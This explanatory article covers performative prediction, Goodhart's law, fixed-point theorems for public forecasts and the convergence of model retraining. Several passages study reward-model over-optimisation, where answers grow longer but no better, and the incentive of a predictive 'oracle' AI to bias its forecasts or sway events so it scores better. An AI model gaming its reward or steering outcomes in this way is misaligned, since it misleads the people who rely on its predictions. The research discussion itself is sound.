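# When measuring or predicting a population changes it: performative feedback and Goodhart's law

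## How a measurement or prediction can change what it describes

A prediction is performative when it causally changes the thing it predicts. In the standard example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default (stop repaying the loan) and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate makes each payment harder to meet, so the applicant becomes more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Performative Prediction* to bring the subject into machine learning. They criticized the bank's model for fitting past outcomes, when what matters to the bank is the outcomes that follow from acting on the model.

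Economists began arguing about such effects in the 1920s. Machine learning adds repetition, because a firm that uses a model usually updates it on new data, some of which the old model has influenced. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes this updating as a closed loop between model and data, and says the predictions that people react to include election polls, epidemiological forecasts, credit scores, advertisements and chatbots.

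### The loop in five steps

The bank cannot observe whether an applicant will be able to repay, so it records what it can observe, such as income, past payments and a credit score. These recorded quantities are the features. A quantity that someone measures and acts on is a proxy, and the thing they care about is the goal. The bank's goal is a loan repaid with interest.

The bank then makes predictions using a model, a formula that turns features into a prediction, such as a 12 per cent chance of default. The bank sets the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by searching for values that would have given a small loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, on past borrowers. With squared loss, a common choice, the penalty is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, so doubling the gap quadruples the penalty. What counts as a good model therefore depends on who is in the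 data. The data distribution gives the frequency of each combination of features and outcome, such as a low income together with a default. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed.

The bank then acts on its predictions, lending to some applicants, refusing others, and charging a third group more. This step matters because a prediction that nobody hears about or acts on cannot change anything.

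Some borrowers then default who would have managed at a lower rate, and others rearrange their finances to get a better score. These responses change the data distribution from the one the bank learned from. Statisticians call any such change a distribution shift. Shifts can also have outside causes, such as a recession, which raises defaults whatever the bank does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts rarely come purely from the model or purely from outside causes, so a bank whose defaults rise after it introduces a new model cannot assume that the model caused the whole increase.

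Finally, the bank fits a new model to the new records and starts using it, and the loop begins again. This retraining is the usual remedy for every kind of distribution shift. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe a similar "machine learning loop" that runs through measurement, models, action and feedback.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's ordinary interest rate. The model predicts 20 per cent, so the bank raises their rate, and 13 per cent default. From the new records, the bank concludes that its estimate was seven points too high. The estimate was actually ten points too high for the ordinary rate, but the higher rate caused an extra three points of defaults. The refitted model starts from 13 per cent. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest,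 as a possible fix, making the prediction depend on the interest rate as well as on the borrower. They think the borrowers who rearrange their finances are the harder problem, because doing so undoes the correlations that the model learned.

Interest rates probably affect default less in practice than the story suggests. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied a Mexican bank that randomly assigned rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent to 144,000 existing cardholders and kept them there for 26 months. Because the assignment was random, differences in default between the groups came from the rate and not from the kind of borrower who usually pays it. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 per cent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19 per cent. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a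 fall of 8.6 points. Among the newest customers, 36 per cent of whom defaulted, the rate had no effect. Losing a formal job raised default by about seven times as much as the full 30-point cut lowered it.

The bank in the example is right to worry, but in this experiment a very large change in the interest rate altered the outcome for about one borrower in forty, and for none of the riskiest group. The experiment covered one card in one country. The bank had been charging about 55 per cent beforehand, so every group got a reduction, and a rise might have a different effect.

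### What moves, and why it moves

"The population responds" can mean several things. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by which part of the process a decision alters. They treat whether people are reacting strategically as a separate question.

A measurement or prediction can change the measured features, the outcome or the goal itself. The features change when a borrower gets a loan and repays it, which raises their credit score. The outcome changes when a more expensive loan causes a borrower to default who would otherwise have repaid. The goal can change when a news site tries to show readers what interests them, because the articles it chooses may change their opinions and therefore what they want to read. A change in the goal is the hardest to notice, because clicks, the site's proxy for interest,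 may still track readers' interests well as those interests change.

These changes have three causes. One is a decision based on the prediction, such as the bank's choice of interest rate. Another is people trying to look better, which researchers call a strategic response. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who opens several credit lines to improve their file, which does nothing for their ability to repay. The third is a model's output becoming training data for a later model, which happens when people post a chatbot's answers on the web and a developer collects text from the web to train the next chatbot. This requires no decision about anyone and no reaction from anyone.

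Publishing a decision rule can change people's scores alone, or also change the quality the scores are meant to measure. Suppose a college publishes its admissions rule. One applicant drills for the entrance test and raises their score without becoming better prepared, while another studies the subject and improves both their score and their preparation. Both are responding to the rule because they want to get in, but the first makes the score less informative, while the second may be doing just what the college hoped for. These responses can be difficult to tell apart in practice, and Pagan and colleagues note that many studies of strategic behaviour blur the two.

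Acting on a prediction can also change which data get recorded. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and a police force records crime mostly where it patrols. Refitting a model on such records can make it very inaccurate, even if the borrowers and neighbourhoods themselves don't change. Losing users has a similar effect. If a voice assistant understands non-native speakers badly and they stop using it, the next version is trained mainly on data from native speakers.

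The kind of change matters for retraining. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes but people with given features behave as they did before, so the old relationship between features and outcomes still holds. In concept shift, the same features now go with a different outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospital examples. A triage system may cause covariate shift by changing which patients turn up without changing how symptoms relate to illness. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted, and so gets them extra care, causes concept shift because it changes the link between their features and their outcomes.

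### Predictions that confirm or defeat themselves

A performative prediction can move the outcome towards or away from what was predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate both cases with video recommendations and traffic forecasts in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently. Visitors tend to click on what is in front of them, so the prediction is self-fulfilling in that it helps to make itself true. When a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers take that road and fill it up, which makes the forecast self-defeating.

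Kehrenberg and colleagues picture the end of a concert, with the main road partly blocked and a small country road that looks faster. If enough drivers follow advice to take the country road, it stops being faster. A simulation study, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), supports part of this. As more simulated drivers used navigation services, their routes became less varied and traffic gathered on fewer roads. This concentration makes a service's forecast wrong only if the extra cars slow the recommended road by more than the service allowed for.

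Neither direction is good or bad in itself. A hospital wants its readmission forecasts to prove wrong, since a high-risk flag prompts a follow-up visit meant to keep the patient at home. Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with a model that predicts death, where a high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Judging these two models by their error rates will rank them in the wrong order. The first looks worse than it was because its warnings did not come true. The second looks better, and its accuracy would not reveal a patient who could have lived.

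### Goodhart's law and its four categories

Goodhart's law describes a related problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the better-known, more general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

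In his 2017 essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. His examples mostly use height as a proxy for basketball skill. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the four mechanisms further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. If height is the proxy for basketball ability, a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone changes one variable to affect another that it correlates with but does not cause, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow. In adversarial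 Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Reward models, which are trained on human or AI judgements to score another model's answers, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to score answers by their length. Choosing the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better.

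Whether the bank's loop is a case of Goodhart's law seems to depend on how the law is defined. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that gaming a credit score is an instance of the law, but that performative prediction is not just another name for it, since nobody on the congested country road was manipulating anything. This is a fair reply to the popular wording of the law, but it is less effective against Manheim and Garrabrant, whose causal category doesn't require a manipulator. In one of their examples, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. The bank looks rather like that planner when it raises its rates. The applicant with the extra credit lines is closer to another of their examples, the player who lies about his height.

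The performative feedback loop fits Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories of Goodhart effect badly in two ways. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, but when a high-risk label helps to cause a default, labels and defaults become more closely correlated, even as the bank loses money. Their models also describe pressure on a fixed proxy, whereas a bank that refits its model replaces the proxy in every round. The loop might still be a special case of one category, fall outside all four, or be a process that can produce any of them, depending on who responds and how. The answer depends partly on definitions and partly on how populations and refitted models actually behave.

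### What each kind of evidence can establish

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model moves the population only a little. The proof assumes these conditions, so a bank would need data to check whether its own borrowers respond that weakly to changes in its model.

Experiments on people can show that one step in the loop causes the next, but they usually test only one such link. In the Mexican study, a lottery set the interest rates. This makes the comparison trustworthy, but it also means the study cannot show what happens when a prediction sets the rates and a refitted model sets them again a year later.

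Records of deployed systems can cover the whole feedback loop at full scale, but it is difficult to infer causes from them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a model always gives the same score to people with the same features, the records cannot show what those people would have done under a different score. That comparison is possible in some settings, such as where the predictions were partly random or came in a few coarse bands, provided that someone saved the predictions along with the outcomes. Many firms' records may not meet these conditions.

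Researchers have the most control in training runs. They can fit a model, let it write text or score another model's answers, refit on the result, and repeat the sequence with one factor changed. But the population in these experiments is made up of documents and other models, and borrowers, drivers and patients may respond in ways that no training run includes.

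## Theory: can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, though many of his contemporaries hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change economic activity, and so change the outcome it was meant to predict. He believed this problem arises in predicting any social event, though it does not arise in predicting an eclipse.

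Suppose a ministry forecasts a high wheat price for next year. Farmers plant more wheat, so the price turns out lower than forecast. The ministry could allow for this by publishing a lower forecast, but farmers would respond to that too, and the ministry would have to correct it again. If these corrections never end, no published forecast can be right, however good the ministry's data are.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described an effect in the opposite direction. In his fictional example, the Last National Bank is thriving in 1932 until its depositors come to believe it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His definition, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes, requires the original belief to be false, a condition that machine learning researchers usually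 drop. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination.

Merton's bank run shows that a belief can come true because people act on it. This doesn't help Morgenstern's forecasters much, because they want to be right whichever way people react.

### The theorem of 1954

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in work on prices, and Herbert Simon answered him in work on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction will come true despite its effects.

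A forecaster publishes a forecast p, and the outcome is y. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The response function R gives the outcome that follows each forecast, so y = R(p). A forecast is correct if R(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that R has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount.

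To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. The outcome always lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Since R is continuous, g is too, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1. A forecast of that p is correct. On a graph, R is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

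A forecaster who knows R can also avoid the ministry's endless corrections by solving R(p) = p first and publishing only the solution.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers forecasts that the intermediate value theorem doesn't, those with several numbers, such as the vote shares of three parties or the prices of twenty crops. It says that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set (one without holes or dents) into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible vote shares of three parties form such a set, a triangle. So if the result responds continuously to the forecast, at least one three-party forecast would come true if published.

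### An election with numbers

Suppose a candidate would win 53 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. In one electorate, voters like to back a winner, so each point by which the forecast p exceeds 50 per cent adds half a point to the candidate's share. This is a bandwagon response, and the candidate wins R(p) = 53 + ½(p − 50) per cent. In another electorate, voters sympathize with whoever is behind, so each such point subtracts half a point from the candidate's share. This is an underdog response, with R(p) = 53 − ½(p − 50).

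| Published forecast | Result with bandwagon voters | Result with underdog voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 53 |
| 52 | 54 | **52** |
| 53 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| 56 | **56** | 50 |

A pollster who publishes the candidate's actual support, 53 per cent, is wrong in both electorates. The correct public forecast is 56 per cent for the bandwagon voters and 52 per cent for the underdog voters. (Whether real voters behave in either way is a question for experiments.)

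Now suppose that some of the candidate's supporters vote only if the forecast is below 50 per cent. The candidate gets 52 per cent if they vote and 48 per cent if they don't. No forecast is correct, because R drops from 52 to 48 at a forecast of 50 and so never meets the diagonal.

Jumps like this are likely wherever someone acts on a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. The example assumes, for simplicity, that there will be many cases exactly when there is no distancing. A forecast above one half therefore guarantees few cases, and any other forecast guarantees many.

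Their solution is to forecast the outcome of each possible action, such as many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Both statements are correct whatever the government then does. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of air pollution. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action chosen. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government decides, the forecaster has to condition on their behavior as well.

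A forecaster can also handle a jump by randomizing. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo considers an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who flips a coin to choose between 50 per cent and a very slightly higher number will be right on average, because the two errors cancel. Each individual forecast is still off by a point, so this is a weaker kind of success than Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind.

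The guarantee can also fail in more realistic economic models. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction used only a very narrow class of data.

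### Finding a correct forecast, and choosing one

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. One natural method is to work out how people would react to a first forecast, use the result as the second forecast, and repeat. With the underdog voters above, this gives 53, 51.5, 52.25, 51.875 and so on, and the error halves each time. But suppose each point above 50 in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by a point and a half. The correct forecast is then 51.2 per cent, and the same method gives 53, 48.5, 55.25 and 45.1, moving further from it each time. Hardt describes retraining models as a search for fixed points too, and retraining can fail for a similar reason.

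A forecaster who knew R exactly could solve the equation directly, without making successive corrections. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster would need to know every equation and their own credibility. The price of a good in that model depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the published forecast and how far they believe it, so each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is.

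How much credibility matters depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe it.

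Perdomo shows that forecasters don't need to know R if they get enough attempts. The method suits problems like forecasting heart disease for a long series of patients, where each patient's forecast affects only that patient's treatment and health. After each prediction, the forecaster sees the outcome and adjusts, using an algorithm designed to stay calibrated even if an opponent picks the outcomes. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients given a 30 per cent risk fall ill.) After n patients, the forecaster handles each new one by choosing at random among the n prediction rules used so far. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however many jumps R has. This is an advance on the 1954 result, but it depends on the response staying the same over many cases, so it doesn't help someone forecasting a single election or next year's recession.

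There may also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response function is R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). It has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, where one of the brackets is zero, so the newspaper could publish any of these three numbers and be exactly right.

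Accuracy therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the forecast that almost certainly saves the bank to the one that almost certainly ruins it. If it reaches its forecast by repeated correction, the result depends on where it starts: 50 per cent leads down to 10, and 70 per cent leads up to 90. The newspaper can be right in this case, despite Morgenstern's worry that public forecasters could not be, but its choice of forecast also largely decides whether the bank survives.

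### The objection that people come in whole numbers

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert criticized Simon's proof on three grounds. First, Simon had treated votes as a continuous quantity, although an election has a whole number of voters. Second, he had tried to prove by mathematics alone that correct public predictions are possible, which is a claim about the world. Third, the proof seemed redundant, because everyone knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. Simon defended his result in a reply and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the first objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices.

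Barrow and Aubert are right that the theorem does not strictly apply, but this makes little difference in a large electorate. Suppose a million people vote and each would change their mind at a slightly different forecast. R then moves in steps of one vote. The proof's reasoning still shows that the outcome crosses from above the forecast to below it somewhere, and since the step there is at most one vote, some forecast misses by no more than one vote. Large jumps in R are the problem. They occur when, say, 20,000 people all change their minds at the same forecast, as the supporters who stayed at home did, and they would be a problem even if votes were infinitely divisible.

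Aubert's second objection is fair as a warning, because Simon's proof assumes that voters respond smoothly, and mathematics cannot show that real voters do. The charge of redundancy is weaker, because past forecasts may have come true because voters ignored them, which would not show that forecasters can be right when voters react.

### Why paying for accuracy can reward a wrong forecast

Even a forecaster who knows the correct forecast may not want to publish it. A scoring rule grades a forecast against what then happens. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the event always expects the best score from reporting their true belief. Two examples are squared loss, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text.

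Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast affects the event, these rules can give a false forecast a lower expected penalty than the correct one. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20 per cent plus a third of the published forecast. The only correct forecast is 30 per cent, which has an expected penalty of 0.21 under the squared rule. Publishing 10 per cent instead lowers the chance of a run to about 23 per cent and the expected penalty to 0.197.

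The reason is that the expected penalty has two parts. If q is the actual chance of the event, the penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. Starting from a correct forecast, a small lie barely raises the first part, because the square of a small error is tiny, but it can noticeably reduce the second by making the event more predictable. A small lie can therefore lower the expected penalty unless the forecast has no influence on the event at that point or the event's chance is 50 per cent, where a small change in probability barely affects the uncertainty.

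Other strictly proper rules have the same flaw. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any of them, an incorrect forecast can score better than the only correct one, even when the forecast has only moderate influence on the event. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly when it is 0 or 1. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so this result is weak evidence about real forecasters.

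For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to correct as desired. They proved that no proper scoring rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. Even the two-outcome rules are impractical because the stakes have to vary enormously. A human forecaster might win millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half.

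Making a separate forecast for each possible action, as in the Covid example, does not remove the incentive to lie. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has 25 per cent, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the better action, and the forecaster's expected squared penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster gives an accurate forecast for the worse action but claims that the better one has only a 20 per cent chance, the manager picks the worse action, which halves the chance of success. The forecaster's expected penalty falls to about 0.19, and the false forecast is never tested because the manager does not take the better action.

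One remedy is to give the forecaster a share of whatever the manager gains, so that both benefit from the better action. Another is to keep the part of the penalty that comes from error and drop the part that comes from the event's uncertainty. This requires an estimate of the actual probability, and the method of Boeken and colleagues needs at least two observed outcomes for each action taken. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the best forecast, then updating the probabilities and repeating. A forecaster trained this way has no incentive to make events more predictable. If the process settles, it settles on a correct forecast. When several forecasts would be correct, as with the newspaper and the bank, it may settle on the one that ruins the bank.

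Oesterheld and colleagues consider proposals for "oracle" AI, which would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. If its training rewards the score that results from publishing each prediction, such a system has an incentive to influence events, so it may not be safe even though it only makes predictions.

### The Lucas critique and rational expectations

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the practice of fitting a statistical model to past data and using it to predict the effects of a new policy. People's behavior in the past data depended on the policies they expected at the time, so if a new policy changes their expectations, the fitted relationships may no longer hold. In the usual example, some past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But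 once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and much of the gain in employment disappears.

Perdomo places the question of whether social events are predictable at the heart of the Lucas critique. But Lucas's warning applies even if nobody publishes a forecast, because people are reacting to the policy. Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out from these how people would respond. This is close to working out R itself, and it helps only if the economist has correctly identified what stays the same.

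The other approach, rational expectations, dates from a 1961 paper by John Muth. It assumes that people's expectations agree, on average, with the predictions of the economic model that describes them. If farmers' plantings depend on the price they expect, the model's solution is a price that comes about when farmers expect it. This is the same fixed point as in Grunberg and Modigliani, but the economist assumes that people already expect this price, so a public forecast of it changes nothing.

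Morgenstern had attacked an early version of this assumption in 1935: perfect foresight, which is rational expectations without uncertainty. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) quotes his complaint that economic theories of perfect foresight describe "demigods" instead of ordinary people, since every individual would have to master all of economic theory.

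A common defence is that people can learn from their mistakes until their expectations are right. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which this fails. The chance of an event depends on the average belief about it through an S-shaped curve, much as business confidence affects business. People update their beliefs after each outcome and gradually forget the distant past. Occasionally someone makes an error, or a newcomer with random beliefs replaces them. People never come to agree, and the average belief seems to settle at one of the curve's fixed points, sometimes for a very long time, before suddenly reversing. The rate of these reversals is roughly proportional to λe^(−A/λ), where λ is the speed of forgetting and A is a constant. If A is 1, lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes reversals about 300 times rarer, so people with long memories could live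 through decades of apparent stability between reversals.

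## Theory: when retraining settles down

Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster publishes one number, whereas a bank's credit model gives each applicant a separate prediction, and borrowers can respond by changing their features as well as by defaulting. The bank usually has to use a model to learn how borrowers respond to it, and then it retrains. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining leads to a model that no longer needs to change.

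### The distribution map and the stable model

Their framework adds one object to ordinary machine learning, the distribution map D. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters. Then D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model, or putting it into use. The map can represent any kind of response, including defaults caused by higher rates and borrowers who rearrange their finances. A given model always produces the same distribution, whatever model the bank used before.

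Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a single record z, and E for an average. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data. When the bank retrains, it ignores their effect on the data. It treats the records produced by its current model, θₜ, as fixed and looks for the best fit to them:

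θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this retraining step returns it unchanged. It is then a fixed point, much as a correct public forecast is a fixed point of the response function R. But a stable model need not be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model's formula may be too simple to fit any population exactly, so stability means only that no other parameters would fit the resulting data better.

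### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecaster puts the chance of heads (Y = 1) at 1/2 + θX, while the actual chance is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. The bias would be μ if the forecast had no effect, and ε is the strength of that effect. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2.

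Under squared loss, the best forecast is the observed frequency, so each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. The table tracks the tosses where X is +1.

| Deployed θ | Forecast chance of heads | Actual frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25, where forecast and frequency agree. For other values of μ and ε, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε). (The θ with the lowest performative risk is a different one, 1/3.)

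### Three conditions for convergence

The coin settles because its response to the forecast is weak. Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities to state how weak a response has to be in general.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves when the model changes. The difference between two populations is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the records of one population must move to turn it into the other. If ε is 0.2, changing a parameter by 0.1 moves records by at most 0.02 on average. The coin's ε is its sensitivity in this sense.

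A loss is γ-strongly convex if its plot against the parameters curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. The plot is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. When γ is large, that point moves only a little if the bowl tilts.

If a record moves by one unit, the slope of its loss at any given θ changes by at most β, the smoothness constant.

In symbols, with W for the earth mover's distance, ‖ ‖ for ordinary distance and ∇ℓ for the slope of the loss as the parameters vary:

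- Sensitivity: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖
- Strong convexity: ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²
- Smoothness: ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance. Mathematicians call this a linear rate, although the error shrinks exponentially. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the error about a thousandfold, but if it is 0.99, the same improvement can take nearly 700 rounds. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals ε, which is 0.2 and matches the table.

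### The contraction argument

The proof compares two starting models, θ and φ. Suppose two banks have identical pools of borrowers, and one uses θ while the other uses φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models they get by retraining.

1. By sensitivity, the distance between the two banks' populations is at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. G(φ) is the lowest point of the second bank's bowl, so the average slope there is zero on the second bank's data. On the first bank's data, the slope at that same point may not be zero, but by smoothness it is at most β times the distance between the populations, or εβ‖θ − φ‖.
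3. The lowest point of the first bank's bowl is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the lowest point, so at G(φ) it is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
4. Therefore γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

(The full proof also covers a best fit at the edge of the permitted range, where the slope may not be zero.)

If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the two banks' models closer together. Retraining is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it. The 1954 theorem establishes only that a fixed point exists. This result also gives a way to find it, but it requires the population's response to be weak, whereas Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required only that the response be continuous.

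### How retraining fails

Suppose θ is a forecast between 0 and 1, with squared loss. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 if θ is lower. This could happen if a government prevents an outbreak whenever forecasters call one likely. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, and no finite ε bounds the population's response, because even a tiny change in θ reverses the outcome if it crosses 1/2.

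Perdomo and colleagues also give a counterexample for each of the theorem's other conditions:

- **No strong convexity.** The outcome is y = εθ, the loss is βyθ, and θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This loss is a straight slope with no curve, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. Any positive θ makes −0.5 the best fit, and −0.5 makes 0.5 the best fit. Retraining jumps between the ends however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable.
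- **No smoothness.** The outcome is again εθ, but the loss has a sharp bend whose position depends on the data. Starting from 2, retraining goes to −1/(2ε), then back to 2, and repeats. A weaker response makes the swings larger.
- **Too much sensitivity.** The outcome is 1 + εθ, with squared loss, so β equals γ and retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 0.5, the models are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If ε is 1, each round adds 1 and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, a stable model exists at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15.

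These examples show that the theorem would not hold for every problem if its conditions were weaker. Retraining may still settle on a particular problem that doesn't meet them. In the paper's credit simulation, retraining in small steps settled for some sensitivities even though none of them met the proof's condition for that method.

### Smaller updates, neural networks and memory

The theorem assumes that the bank finds the exact best fit every time and sees its whole population, but a real bank sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues extended the proof to samples, but the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more practical 2020 result by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each record. This method converges to the stable model under the same condition,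 ε < γ/β, and its expected squared error after k records is roughly proportional to 1/k.

A bank can deploy the adjusted model after every record, or keep adjusting it in private and deploy less often. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but takes more data overall. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that deploying after every record works well when the population responds weakly to the model, while waiting converges faster when the response is stronger.

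Neural networks need a different argument because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measured the change in a model by how far its predictions move. Squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction even when the network is complicated. Using this measure, they proved that retraining can converge to a unique set of predictions, though many different parameters might produce them.

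In exchange, they need a stricter condition on sensitivity, under which a new model may make some kinds of record more or less common but cannot produce records that were impossible before. They showed that if sensitivity is measured by the earth mover's distance instead, retraining can alternate forever even when the population responds very weakly. Their proof also assumes that each round finds the best-fitting network, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

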